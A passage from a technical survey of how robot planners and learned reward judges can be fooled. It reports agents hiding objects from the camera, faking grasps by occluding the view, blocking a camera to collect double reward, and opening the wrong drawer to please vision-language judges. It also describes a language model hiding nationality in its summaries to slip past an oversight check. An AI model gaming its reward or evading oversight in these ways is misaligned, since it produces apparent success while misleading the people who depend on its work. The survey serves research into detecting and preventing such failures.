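Pressing the gripper against the lens also hides the toolbox, but it changes every patch, all 196 of them in DINO-WM. If each dark patch differs from the goal by 8, again an invented number, the total is 196 × 8 = 1,568, compared with 120 for doing nothing. Blocking the lens would lower the total only if the visible scene already differed from the goal by more than 8 per patch on average, and with the toolbox in view the average is about 0.6.

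If a printed copy of the goal image fills the frame exactly, every patch matches and the distance falls to nearly zero, whatever is on the table. Few robots have such a print within reach, and a planner could choose to use it only if the world model predicted the resulting view.

The argument against blocking the lens is weaker for an encoder that produces one embedding for the whole image, because there is no sum over patches. If each of LeWorldModel's 192 numbers has mean zero and variance one, as its training encourages, the expected squared distance between two unrelated scenes is 2 × 192 = 384. That is a distance of about 19.6, close to the median of 19.7 that Bhosikar and colleagues measured. The expected squared distance between a scene and an embedding of all zeros is only 192. So if a blocked lens produced an embedding near zero, it could halve the cost when the current view has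 little in common with the goal. But a dark image is unlike anything in the training recordings, so its embedding could be anywhere.

### A simulated hand in front of an object

The best-known case of a robot exploiting a camera's viewpoint involved human judges. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, described a way to train an agent without writing a reward function. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A network r̂ learns to assign rewards that explain these choices, using the formula

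P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over the two clips. The agent then trains to maximize r̂, while people go on comparing new clips. On simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Contractors typically spent three to five seconds on each comparison.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects but instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the human raters judge depth. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such incidents, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the raters seeing the scene from only one perspective.

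Unlike in image planning, where a planner compares embeddings with a goal image, human raters judged the clips here. The behaviour also developed during training, as raters preferred clips that looked like grasps and the learned reward came to favor them. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the false grasp occurred.

The geometry is the same for an encoder as for a rater. A single camera gives only indirect evidence of depth. If the object is 100 cm from the lens and the gripper is 80 cm away on the same line of sight, the two overlap in the image, and the gripper looks 25 percent larger than it would at the object. A rater with a few seconds to decide may miss the difference in size. An encoder will miss it too if its embedding changes little with the gripper's size. A second camera at the side would show the 20 cm gap.

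### Blocking a camera to score twice

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built a small simulation in which an agent could earn more reward by blocking a camera, then tried to prevent it from doing so. The simulation, called Camera Dropbox, is a grid world, usually four squares by four, with an agent, two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row points along the row toward the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent is supposed to push in one box, but if it first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, it can put both boxes in the hole.

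The agent trains on an observed reward of +1 for every box. The researchers judge it by an ideal reward, which it never receives, of +1 for the first box and −1 for each later one. Each step also carries a penalty of 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The table shows the totals if the intended solution takes 8 steps and the blocked-camera solution takes 20. Both step counts are invented.

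| What the agent does | Observed reward | Ideal reward |
|---|---|---|
| pushes in one box | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes | 1.80 | −0.20 |

Scoring twice earns more than scoring once, regardless of the exact number of steps. Fifty steps subtract only 0.50, so scoring twice earns at least 1.50, while scoring once earns less than 1. An ordinary learner that maximizes the total over the episode therefore learns to block the camera.

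MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent maximizes only the reward for its next action, but this reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Pushing a box in front of the camera lowers the reward by 0.01 immediately and raises it only several steps later, so short-sighted training gives the agent no reason to do it. The overseer's estimate still guides the agent toward the hole. Farquhar and colleagues simulated the overseer by working out the best policy for the ideal reward, calculating how much reward that policy could still collect from each state, and adding random noise.

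With accurate approval, the short-sighted agent pushed in one box, and agents that optimized over longer horizons began to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent had to optimize further ahead to do well. Even when the approval was very noisy, the agent performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera. With no approval, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided blocking better than with very noisy approval.

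These results came from an exact calculation over all the states of the grid. The researchers also trained neural networks by trial and error and found the same contrast between the two methods. MONA removed the behaviour from a network that started out always blocking the camera. In another version, blocking the camera took up to three translucent boxes, and the agent could safely look further ahead when more boxes were needed.

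The experiment shows that an agent can learn to disable a sensor when doing so increases its reward, but it doesn't test how covering the camera affects latent distance. The camera only ends the episode, and nothing compares its picture with a goal. The simulated overseer also had access to the intended solution, which a person supervising a new task may not have.

For an image planner, a shorter horizon would prevent only covers that take many steps to set up. Covering the toolbox with the cloth may be one of these, since fetching the cloth brings no benefit until it lies over the toolbox. But moving the arm in front of a mismatch can take a single action and lower the distance immediately. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent single-step failures like this, and V-JEPA 2-AC already looks only one action ahead.

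Approval based on resulting images might also fail. In another experiment, a language model summarized loan applications and then decided on them, and was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality. When the researchers based approval of a summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model reached from it, the trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its observed consequences. A predicted image forecasts those consequences, so a cover that makes the latent distance misleadingly small could also win approval based on images.

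### The delusion box

The theory behind these cases is older than the experiments. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined an agent with a device that can rewrite everything it observes. They called it a delusion box. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program d for the box. If the environment sends the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

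o = d(oᵉ)

At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. The question is which agents would reprogram it.

One of their agents has a goal that depends only on its observations, and it values success less the longer it takes, with each extra step halving the value. Suppose the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal has n steps, reaching the goal honestly takes l actions, and the agent gives the box a probability P of existing. Using the box is then worth more than P·2⁻ⁿ, and working honestly is worth less than 2⁻ˡ. The agent will use the box at the latest when

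P > 2ⁿ⁻ˡ

If one false observation is enough and reaching the goal honestly takes six actions, the threshold is 2⁻⁵, or about 3 percent. Ring and Orseau make similar arguments for an agent that maximizes reward and for one that tries to predict its observations. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because observations it wrote itself teach it little about the world. These arguments are informal, and not all are complete proofs. They also concern idealized agents, some of which no computer could run.

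An image planner has the vulnerable kind of goal, because its cost depends only on the observation. It lacks a delusion box, a device that can produce any image at will, so it is limited to the views it can create with cloths, arms and other objects. The printed copy of the goal image comes closest to such a device.

In the dungeon game *NetHack*, one task is to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. *Motif* (2023) trained an agent on this task with an extra reward derived from a language model's judgments of progress. The agent succeeded about 40 percent of the time, but Dharna and colleagues explain that it did so without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which made the character hallucinate, so that monsters changed their appearance at random. When a nearby monster took on the Oracle's appearance, the game's success check counted the task as complete.

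The researchers then required the agent not to be hallucinating when it stands beside the Oracle. With both rewards, the agent still solved the task, though less often. According to Dharna and colleagues, earlier methods had not found the loophole, and the researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored more effectively. This fits the earlier suggestion that a better planner may find more substitutes.

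### Goals about states instead of images

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that an agent can avoid self-delusion if its goal refers to the world. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then computes the value of an outcome from the states in that model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he cannot see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about the dogs themselves, so he would avoid anything that kept him from knowing how they are.

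For a goal that depends on a single fact s, the formula is

U = P(s is true | history) · u(true) + P(s is false | history) · u(false)

Let s be "the mug is on the coaster", worth 1 if true and 0 if false. After a colleague takes the mug away, a good model might still give s a probability of 2 percent, so U = 0.02. Covering the coaster reveals nothing new about the mug, so U stays at 0.02 even if the view now looks more like the goal image. Bringing the mug back would raise U.

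Hibbard supports this with two examples but does not prove it for agents in general. The approach also requires some advance knowledge of the environment. The designer has to specify what counts as a mug, and the specification must match something in the agent's learned model. If it matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps looking for a match. Hibbard's later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, adds that an inaccurate model causes much simpler failures. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. A robot whose model classifies an apple as a mug would likewise put the wrong object on the coaster without altering its own view.

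Using a world model is not enough for a planner to meet Hibbard's condition, because the model predicts only the embeddings of camera views. If the arm is about to pass in front of the coaster, the correct prediction is the embedding of a view that shows the arm. Even a perfect model of this kind represents only what the camera will show, not what lies behind the arm, so the goal is still about images.

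Memory could help, but these systems have little of it. Yamada and Tsai (2026) point out in *PhiJEPA* that some other world models carry forward a running estimate of the hidden state, whereas DINO-WM relies on a short history of frames. Their version of DINO-WM receives three frames spaced five simulator steps apart, so once an object has been out of view for about fifteen steps, none of those frames shows it.

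This might make the robot cover and uncover the toolbox repeatedly. Suppose the toolbox has been under the brown cloth for longer than the history lasts. The model has no record of it and may predict that lifting the cloth will reveal bare wood, at a cost of 0 instead of 40. The planner lifts the cloth, the toolbox reappears at a cost of 120, and the planner covers it again. A model that remembered the toolbox would prevent this loop, but the planner would still cover the toolbox because the hidden view has a lower cost.

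Training an encoder to represent positions, as Zhu and colleagues did with LeWorldModel, does not remove this limit. A single image cannot show where a completely hidden ball is, although the ball's surroundings may give clues. Hibbard allows a goal to be specified with images, so a picture of a mug on a coaster could in principle identify a state to look for in the model. The latent planner instead uses the picture as a view to reproduce.

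### How encoders respond to hidden regions

Most evidence suggests that current encoders treat a cover as part of the scene, although treating it as missing information could limit the damage. Yamada and Tsai had seven encoders classify photographs damaged in two ways. They either painted a single square over half the image, in the image's average colour, or removed a random three-quarters of the patches before encoding. All seven encoders did better with the patches removed, even though less of the image remained. PhiJEPA, the researchers' own encoder, was 67.9 percent accurate with patches removed and 47.1 percent accurate with the painted square. Part of the difference may arise because scattered patches still show something of every region, while a solid square can hide a whole object.

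PhiJEPA learns to fill in hidden regions of an image. During training, it receives a quarter of the image's patches, often blurred or with altered colours, and predicts the embeddings of other patches. One network predicts their embeddings in a differently distorted copy of the image, and a second converts these predictions into embeddings of the clean image. Developers usually discard such prediction networks after training, but Yamada and Tsai kept them to replace the embeddings of covered patches during planning.

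They tested this on Push-T with DINO-WM's planning method, training a separate world model for each of six frozen encoders. They placed a magenta square over the T-shaped block in the starting image and left the goal image unchanged. The planner made one complete plan and carried it out without using new images. The figures below are success percentages over 150 episodes, and the last column gives the best result from any repair reported for that encoder.

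| Encoder | Clear view | Block covered | Covered, with best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 67 | 28 | 31 (copying the nearest visible patch) |
| LeJEPA | 86 | 29 | 45 (repainting the pixels) |
| DSeq-JEPA | 82 | 28 | 52 (repainting the pixels) |
| iBOT | 88 | 18 | 43 (repainting the pixels) |
| Simple I-JEPA | 77 | 33 | 63 (its own prediction network) |
| PhiJEPA | 80 | 33 | 59 (its own prediction networks) |

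An encoder's success rate with a clear view did not reliably predict its success rate with a cover. iBOT had the highest rate with a clear view, but its rate fell the most when the cover was added. Simple I-JEPA, a version of PhiJEPA without the distortions and the second network, did about as well as PhiJEPA when the rest of the image was sharp. When the researchers also blurred the starting image moderately, PhiJEPA reached 65 percent with its prediction networks, while Simple I-JEPA reached only 25 percent. With stronger blur, PhiJEPA fell to 33 percent, slightly below the 38 percent for iBOT with repainted pixels.

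A retrieval test shows more directly how a cover affects latent distance. Yamada and Tsai covered the block in 300 images and searched 3,300 clear ones for the closest match, using the planner's squared distance. With PhiJEPA's ordinary embeddings, the closest image had the pusher and block in nearly the right places in only 16 percent of cases. With the prediction networks, this rose to 53 percent. DINOv2 scored 42 percent without repair and 44 percent with the best repair. Even after repair, about half the covered views were closest to an image of a different state.

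Yamada and Tsai placed all the covers themselves, so these tests don't show a planner choosing to hide something. They do suggest that after covering part of its view, a robot would find it harder to plan its next movements, including any to remove the cover. The repairs depended on identifying the covered patches, which was easy with a magenta square but would be harder with a brown cloth on a wooden table. The covers also left the physics unchanged, whereas a real cloth or arm can move the objects it touches.

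Filling in hidden regions could also make covering more attractive if the software did it when scoring outcomes as well as when reading the starting view. Suppose the robot drapes the white cloth over the toolbox. Without filling in, this raises the cost from 120 to 140, so the planner rejects it. But if the software recognizes the cloth as a cover and fills in the region from its surroundings, it will probably predict more bare wood. The cost would then fall to nearly zero, whatever the cloth's colour. Yamada and Tsai warn that a prediction network may produce plausible but incorrect content when the visible parts of a scene don't determine the hidden ones, and in this example the planner could lower the cost by creating those conditions.

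## Learned success judges that accept the wrong object

An apple or a cloth can lower a planner's cost because the goal is one particular picture. Developers can replace that picture with a success judge, a learned model that scores from images or video whether a task was done. Some judges are small classifiers trained on pictures of a single task. Others are vision-language models, large networks trained on images and text together, which receive a video of the robot and a written instruction. A judge can learn to ignore differences that don't matter, such as the daylight or the position of the arm, but it may also ignore the difference between the right object and the wrong one.

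### From one picture to a region of pictures

Suppose a robot has to put a book into any free slot on a shelf. A goal image shows the book in one slot, so a robot that tries to match the image has to use that slot even when another is closer. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, instead trained a classifier on pictures of the book in different slots, and the robot then usually chose the nearest one. Its goal was no longer a single image but a region, made up of all the images to which the classifier gives a high probability of success. The reward for reaching a state s is the logarithm of that probability:

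r(s) = log p(success | s)

This is 0 when the classifier is certain of success, about −0.7 at 50 percent and −4.6 at 1 percent.

The boundary of the region depends on the training pictures. Suppose someone trains a classifier on a hundred pictures of a red mug on a coaster and a hundred of an empty coaster. The rule "a mug is on the coaster" separates the two sets perfectly, but so do "something is on the coaster" and "something red is on the coaster". Under either of the last two rules, a red apple on the coaster counts as a success. With latent distance, the apple still scored slightly worse than the mug would have, but a classifier could give both the same score. Adding pictures of apples and cans labeled as failures would exclude the two looser rules, but a training set can't include every object a robot might find.

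### Policies that exploit a classifier

Tests on ordinary pictures may never reveal such a mistake. It matters more once a policy trains on the classifier's score by reinforcement learning, which means repeatedly trying actions and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Singh and colleagues explain that the policy can reach states that are unlike any in the training pictures and that the classifier wrongly labels as successes. The extent of this problem depends strongly on the failure examples, and only a set that covers the whole range of possible states prevents it entirely.

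Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a method, VICE, that collects failure examples automatically. It treats success as an event whose probability the agent should maximize, and it needs only examples of the desired outcome, not demonstrations of how to reach it. The remedy for exploitation is to label every state the policy visits as a failure and to keep retraining the classifier. In the version for robots, the classifier has the form

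D(s, a) = exp(f(s)) / [exp(f(s)) + π(a | s)]

where f is the learned score and π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy chooses action a in state s. Training raises D for the user's success pictures and lowers it for the policy's own experience, and f then serves as the reward.

Suppose a red cloth on the coaster scores well, and the policy learns to return to that state often. Training adds pictures of the cloth to the failure examples, and the next round lowers its score. It adds pictures of real successes to the failure examples too, but these also resemble the user's pictures, which are labeled as successes. The failure label lowers the score of a real success while the success label raises it, so a real success should still score higher than the cloth.

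Singh and colleagues estimated that VICE originally needed millions of steps of experience and, for tasks learned from images, around 50,000 success pictures. They made it practical for a real robot arm by reusing stored experience instead of using only the latest. They also used the current policy to fill in the action for each success picture, since a photograph doesn't include one.

### Asking a person about the likeliest successes

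Their other remedy is to ask the user a few questions during training.

1. The user supplies pictures of successful outcomes, and the system trains the classifier.
2. The robot practises for a fixed number of steps with the classifier's score as its reward and stores the images it sees.
3. The system picks the image with the highest score since the last question and shows it to the user.
4. The user answers whether the image shows a success.
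5. The system adds the image and the answer to the training examples, updates the classifier and lets the robot continue.

When this procedure runs together with VICE, only a "yes" adds an example, because every visited state already counts as a failure.

A common alternative is to request labels for the images the classifier is least sure of, but Singh and colleagues found that this worked less well. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, but it must not classify failures as successes, because the policy learns to reach states that score highly. If the classifier gives an apple on the coaster a 97 percent chance of success and a half-hidden mug 50 percent, Singh and colleagues' method requests a label for the apple image, while the usual method requests one for the mug.

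They tested the methods on a real arm, starting with 80 pictures of success for each task. The robot asked 25 questions while learning to push a mug onto a coaster, 50 while learning to drape a cloth over a box and 75 while learning to shelve a book. Training took 90 minutes to four hours. The table gives the success rate over ten trials, in percent.

| Reward | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
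| fixed classifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VICE | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| questions | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| VICE and questions | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ten trials are too few to be sure of the results in the middle rows, but the fixed classifier failed all 30 of its trials. In simulation, with five training runs per method on each task, the combination was again the most reliable. In the cloth task, the robot also matched the layout without completing the task. When the researchers rewarded it only for bringing its gripper to the right position, it moved the gripper there in a straight line and left the cloth undraped.

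The researchers also smoothed the classifier by training it on blends of two pictures, with the labels blended in the same proportion. The score then rises gradually as the robot approaches success, which makes learning easier. The smoothed classifier would presumably also give an intermediate score to an outcome that looks partly right.

Both remedies might discourage substitution when the mug is missing, although none of these experiments removed the object. VICE would label the apple on the coaster as a failure each time the robot put it there, and the question procedure would soon show the apple to the user. But the classifier has to be retrained while the robot works on the task, so neither remedy would help a judge with frozen weights. The user can also correct only mistakes that are visible in the picture, and the raters who mistook a hovering gripper for a grasp would probably have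 answered "yes".

### Judges for any task

To avoid training a classifier for each task, researchers have built judges that work from the written instruction. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduced two vision-language models that grade a video of a whole attempt from 1 to 5. Large collections of robot recordings contain mostly successes, so the researchers created failures by cutting some videos short and pairing others with an instruction that the robot had not followed. On a test with 2,831 real-robot attempts, their models ranked first and fourth among 22.

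In simulation, they also found that judges with smaller errors on held-out attempts produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. They conclude that accuracy on recorded attempts is a good guide to how well a judge will work in training. That may be true of average performance, but this measure could still miss one particular kind of error.

Changing the instruction paired with a video does not produce every kind of failure example. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that it teaches a judge to recognize when the video shows a different task. When a robot puts something in the wrong place, the instruction stays the same and only one relation in the scene is wrong. To reject a wrong object or destination, a judge needs examples of such failures or must connect the words of the instruction to the objects in view.

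One study tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots. In one video, filmed from the wrist camera, the robot releases a product into the wrong basket, so the correct progress score returns to zero. Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score to full progress, and GPT-6 Luna's score also kept rising. Several judges built for robots lowered their scores at the release and then raised them again. Only one, VLAC-Cut, ended near zero.

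Judges show a similar weakness on the other videos. In 54 cases, the correct score fell after an object was placed at the wrong destination. General-purpose vision-language models detected between 0 and 6 percent of these falls when they received the whole video in order, and between 4 and 35 percent when they compared neighbouring frames. No model reported a fall much more often in these cases than it did in general. The models were clearly better at detecting dropped objects. A judge can recognise a drop as a setback without checking the destination, but without that check a wrong placement looks like progress.

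Liang and colleagues also counted how often a failed attempt scored at least as high as a typical completed one. The 34 failures included wrong objects, wrong destinations and movements that had no effect. The rate was 3 percent for the best judge, Flora-Rewarder, 9 percent for Robometer and 12 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. It was 50 percent for VLAC-Cut, so its correct answer about the basket was not typical. None of the judges could report that the camera didn't show enough to decide, so a covered view could also mislead them.

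Some systems combine the match to the goal with other scores. *EgoForge* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses four scores to train a generator of first-person videos. One measures how similar the final state is to a target picture. The others measure whether the scene stays consistent with the starting view, whether the motion is plausible and whether the images are clear. A video that only showed a still copy of the target picture would match the goal without showing anyone do the task, but the motion score should penalize it.

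For a robot, such terms might help against a printed copy of the goal image but would do little about the apple. A robot that carries an apple to the coaster moves plausibly through the right scene, in clear view of the camera, so only the score for the goal could reveal the substitution.

### Training a robot to open the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement so far of what happens when a policy trains on a judge that accepts the wrong object. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm while the upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers counted a wrong-object failure when the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and did not complete the task.

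The policy had learned from demonstrations to turn random noise into short sequences of movements. The researchers then trained it separately on each of several rewards, for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. One reward was the output of Robometer, a vision-language judge that estimates the probability of success from eight frames and the instruction. Another was the grade from RoboReward-8B, the larger of the two RoboReward models. The control reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer was open. The table gives percentages over 512 test attempts, averaged over five training runs for Robometer and the simulator and three for RoboReward-8B.

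| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1 | 25.7 |
| simulator's measurement | 31.1 | 15.7 |

Both judges made the robot better at the task but also much more likely to open the wrong drawer. This pattern appeared in every run with either judge. Using the simulator's measurement instead raised success by more, and its small rise in wrong-object failures was within the margin of error. After three more runs each with Robometer and the simulator's measurement, the rate of wrong-object failures was 8.3 percentage points higher with Robometer (p = 0.0002).

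The table understates the problem because attempts count as successes even if the robot also pulled the upper drawer open. Such attempts made up about half of Robometer's gain in success over the eight runs, compared with about a quarter under the simulator's measurement.

The researchers then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per condition. After training on Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 percent and success rose from 10.8 to 17.5 percent. After training on the simulator's measurement, wrong-object failures rose only to 10.0 percent, and success rose to 20.0 percent.

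The Robometer paper reported that RoboReward gives high scores to attempts with the wrong object, and that these false successes reinforce the wrong behaviour during training. Luo and colleagues later found the same fault in Robometer and showed that a rising success rate can hide it.

### Why the usual checks miss it

Before training, a developer would normally check whether the judge scores successes above failures. Robometer passes this check, scoring a random success from the initial policy's attempts above a random failure about 85 percent of the time. But most of those failures are easy to recognize because the robot achieves little. The figure is only 54 percent, barely better than guessing, when the comparison includes only wrong-object failures.

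The effect of training follows from a standard formula. Suppose training maximizes the average reward r minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The best policy then changes the probability of each attempt τ from π₀(τ) to

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

When β is large and the policy changes only a little, a type of outcome becomes more frequent exactly when

(average reward of that outcome) > (average reward of all attempts)

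Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. The remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. Successes and wrong-object failures both score well above the overall average, so both become more common at the expense of the other failures, even if the judge doesn't score the wrong drawer higher than the right one.

With stronger optimization, the outcomes with the very highest scores dominate. In another experiment, the researchers left the policy unchanged and trained a selector to choose among 24 fixed noise inputs. In one run with Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A selector trained on the simulator's measurement reached 54 successes. An image planner also picks the best-scored candidate from a list, so this result may be more relevant to planning than the result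 from gentler optimization.

Luo and colleagues also rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell almost to zero. But with "open the top drawer", it still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle drawer. Its scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant. RoboReward-8B made the same error.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a cube of nearly the same red stood nearby. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube the robot used. When the wrong cube stood in that position, training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent. When the researchers swapped the cubes, the same training eliminated wrong stacks. The colours were the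 same in both arrangements, so visual similarity alone cannot predict whether a judge will encourage a substitution.

### Removing the credit for the wrong object

The comparison of averages also works as a test before training. Researchers can run the initial policy, label the outcomes and check whether wrong-object attempts score higher on average than the attempts they could replace. The comparison group is all attempts in the drawer task and only the correct stacks in the stacking task. The test's prediction was correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues tried it.

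The repair removes the credit a robot earns for moving objects that the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated attempt, the software puts those objects back where they started and re-renders the eight frames for Robometer. For the initial policy, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes stayed near 0.6. After training on the new scores, the policy opened the right drawer in 31.3 percent of attempts and committed a wrong-object failure in 16.0 percent, almost the same as with the simulator's measurement. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 percent, with no wrong stacks.

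A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than 1 mm, failed because nearly all successful attempts at the drawer task also nudged another drawer. Under this rule, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts.

The same repair should work in the apple case, because frames re-rendered with the apple back in its starting place would show an empty coaster. But the method needs a simulator that can restore and redraw the scene, so it can help train a policy, not check what a robot has just done in someone's kitchen.

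### If the right drawer could not open

The drawer experiment differs from cases where the goal cannot be reached, because the middle drawer was there and the robot could open it. The robot also had no goal image, and the judges scored videos rather than measuring latent distances. The robot developed the habit of opening the wrong drawer over 5,040 training attempts, whereas a planner can choose a substitute in a single search.

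The rule about averages still suggests that wrong-object failures would grow faster if the middle drawer were jammed. No attempt could succeed, so the average would lose the high scores of successes and, if the other scores stayed the same, fall from 0.32 to about 0.25. Wrong-object failures would then score 0.36 above the average instead of 0.29. The simulator's measurement would give every attempt the same zero reward, so it would not reinforce opening the upper drawer. Robometer's score would improve during training, and a developer would have to track real successes to see that training was achieving nothing.

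## Goals given as words, masks or several pictures

How the user states the goal also affects which look-alikes pass for it. A photograph of a red mug on a coaster specifies the daylight, the arm's pose and everything else in view, while the sentence "put the red mug on the coaster" leaves the rest of the scene open. A looser goal is easier to satisfy because the robot doesn't have to reproduce irrelevant details. But a wrong object that would leave a small distance to the photograph may satisfy a looser goal completely, with no remaining distance to reveal the error.

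### One picture of the final state

A full image of the goal specifies everything the camera can see, but not what is outside the frame or hidden behind something else, which of two identical mugs the robot uses, or how it reaches the goal.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a robot can do with one such picture and no intermediate ones. The system, a larger successor to V-JEPA 2-AC, uses a newer frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, and world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, trained on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. The planner again minimizes absolute differences, now summed over two camera views, one from the left of the real Franka arm and one from its wrist. To record a goal, the researchers ran the arm through a set motion and placed the object in its grasp by hand, so the arm had already been in every pictured pose.

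They also tested two vision-language-action policies, π₀-FAST and π₀.₅, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The table gives success rates in percent.

| System | Goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | one image | 67 | 50 | 27 |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | one image | 60 | 30 | 21 |
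| π₀-FAST | text | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π₀.₅ | text | 5 | 0 | 53 |

The systems were trained differently, so the comparison is only rough. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the two policies failed at lifting because verbs such as "lift" are rare in the recordings used to fine-tune them. An image planner avoids this problem because a picture contains no verbs. It was weak at pick-and-place, where the final picture doesn't show that the robot must first fetch the object.

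In one of their simulated tasks, the robot has to push an object. The arm's pose is the same at the start and in the goal image, and only the object's position differs, so copying the pose does not count as success. No model trained with less than about 10²² operations had any success, even though the object only had to move toward its target. Reaching a pose took roughly a hundredth of that compute. If the pictured mug is missing, a small model may therefore only match the arm's pose, while a large one may also be able to bring a substitute, though Zholus and colleagues did not test this.

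### Several pictures in order

V-JEPA 2-AC uses three goal images in sequence for pick-and-place tasks, which leaves fewer look-alike scenes that could pass for success. For the mug, the images would show it in the gripper, then near the coaster, then on it. An empty gripper hovering over the coaster may come close to matching the last image, but the robot would have missed the first goal of holding the mug. Goal images closer to the current scene also make the search easier, as Sakib and colleagues found when they replaced a distant goal with frames from a demonstration.

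But each added picture may show something the robot cannot do. If the mug is missing, all three pictures are infeasible. If the mug is there but a box blocks the side where the gripper holds it in the first picture, the robot could still reach the final state by grasping the mug from the other side, but following the first picture would lead it toward the box. If each picture has an independent 5 percent chance of being infeasible, the chance that at least one of three is infeasible is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

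Giving the goal as a series of pictures can also make a robot keep a substituted object. If there is no mug to grasp, the closest match to the first picture may be a gripper holding the apple. The second picture also shows something in the gripper, so putting the apple down would make the match worse. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner moves to the next picture after a fixed number of steps, whether or not it has matched the current one.

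*Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the robot moves to the next stage only when a classifier labels the current one successful. If the mug were missing, the robot would stay at the first stage unless the classifier accepted the apple.

### A mask or a close-up of one object

Another option is to point at the object. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, gave a robot a mask, a black-and-white image in which a white box marks the target. The software draws a new mask at every step, and the policy receives it together with the camera image. There is no planner and no picture of a finished state. The policy learns by trial and error, and its reward can come from the mask itself:

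r = 2 / (1 + e^(−10m)) − 1

where m is the fraction of the image that the mask covers. The camera sits near the gripper, so the target looks larger as the arm approaches. A mask covering 1 percent of the image earns 0.05, one covering 10 percent earns 0.46, and one covering half earns 0.99.

This goal specifies where the target is in the image, but not the arm's pose, the background, the other objects or even what the target looks like. It also doesn't specify where the target should go, so on its own it can express "reach this mug" but not "put it on the coaster".

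In simulation, two kinds of arm learned to come within 10 cm of a household object marked by a mask. They succeeded in 99.9 percent of trials, both with the fifteen objects used in training and with five new ones. Policies given the target's exact position instead of a mask succeeded in about 99 percent. Shahriar and colleagues also tried a close-up photograph of the target and a CLIP embedding of its description, but the policies learned poorly with either. A close-up preserves the object's colour and shape but, unlike a mask, doesn't show where the object is in the scene, so the policy still has to find it.

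Masks also helped with picking objects up. The researchers gave the mask reward only when the target appeared between the fingers, and nine of eleven training runs exceeded 90 percent success. With exact positions and a reward for closeness, only two of eleven did. In the failed runs, the gripper hovered near the object without lifting it, another case of matching the layout without completing the task.

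The simulator stores the position of every object, but a real robot needs a detector to draw the mask. The researchers trained one policy in simulation, then ran it on a real arm with masks from Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects matching a written phrase. The arm came within 15 cm of familiar objects in 96 percent of trials and of new ones in 92 percent.

The same detector, Grounding DINO, failed when another arm had to learn from scratch using its masks. It often marked things that were not the target, and the policy pursued the reward from these false masks instead of reaching the object. With a different detector, Detic, the arm learned the task within 60,000 steps. The two Grounding DINO experiments used different arms and objects, so the second scene may have been harder for the detector. But the policies also used its masks differently. The policy trained in simulation only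 followed them, whereas the one learning from scratch was rewarded for finding views that produced large masks.

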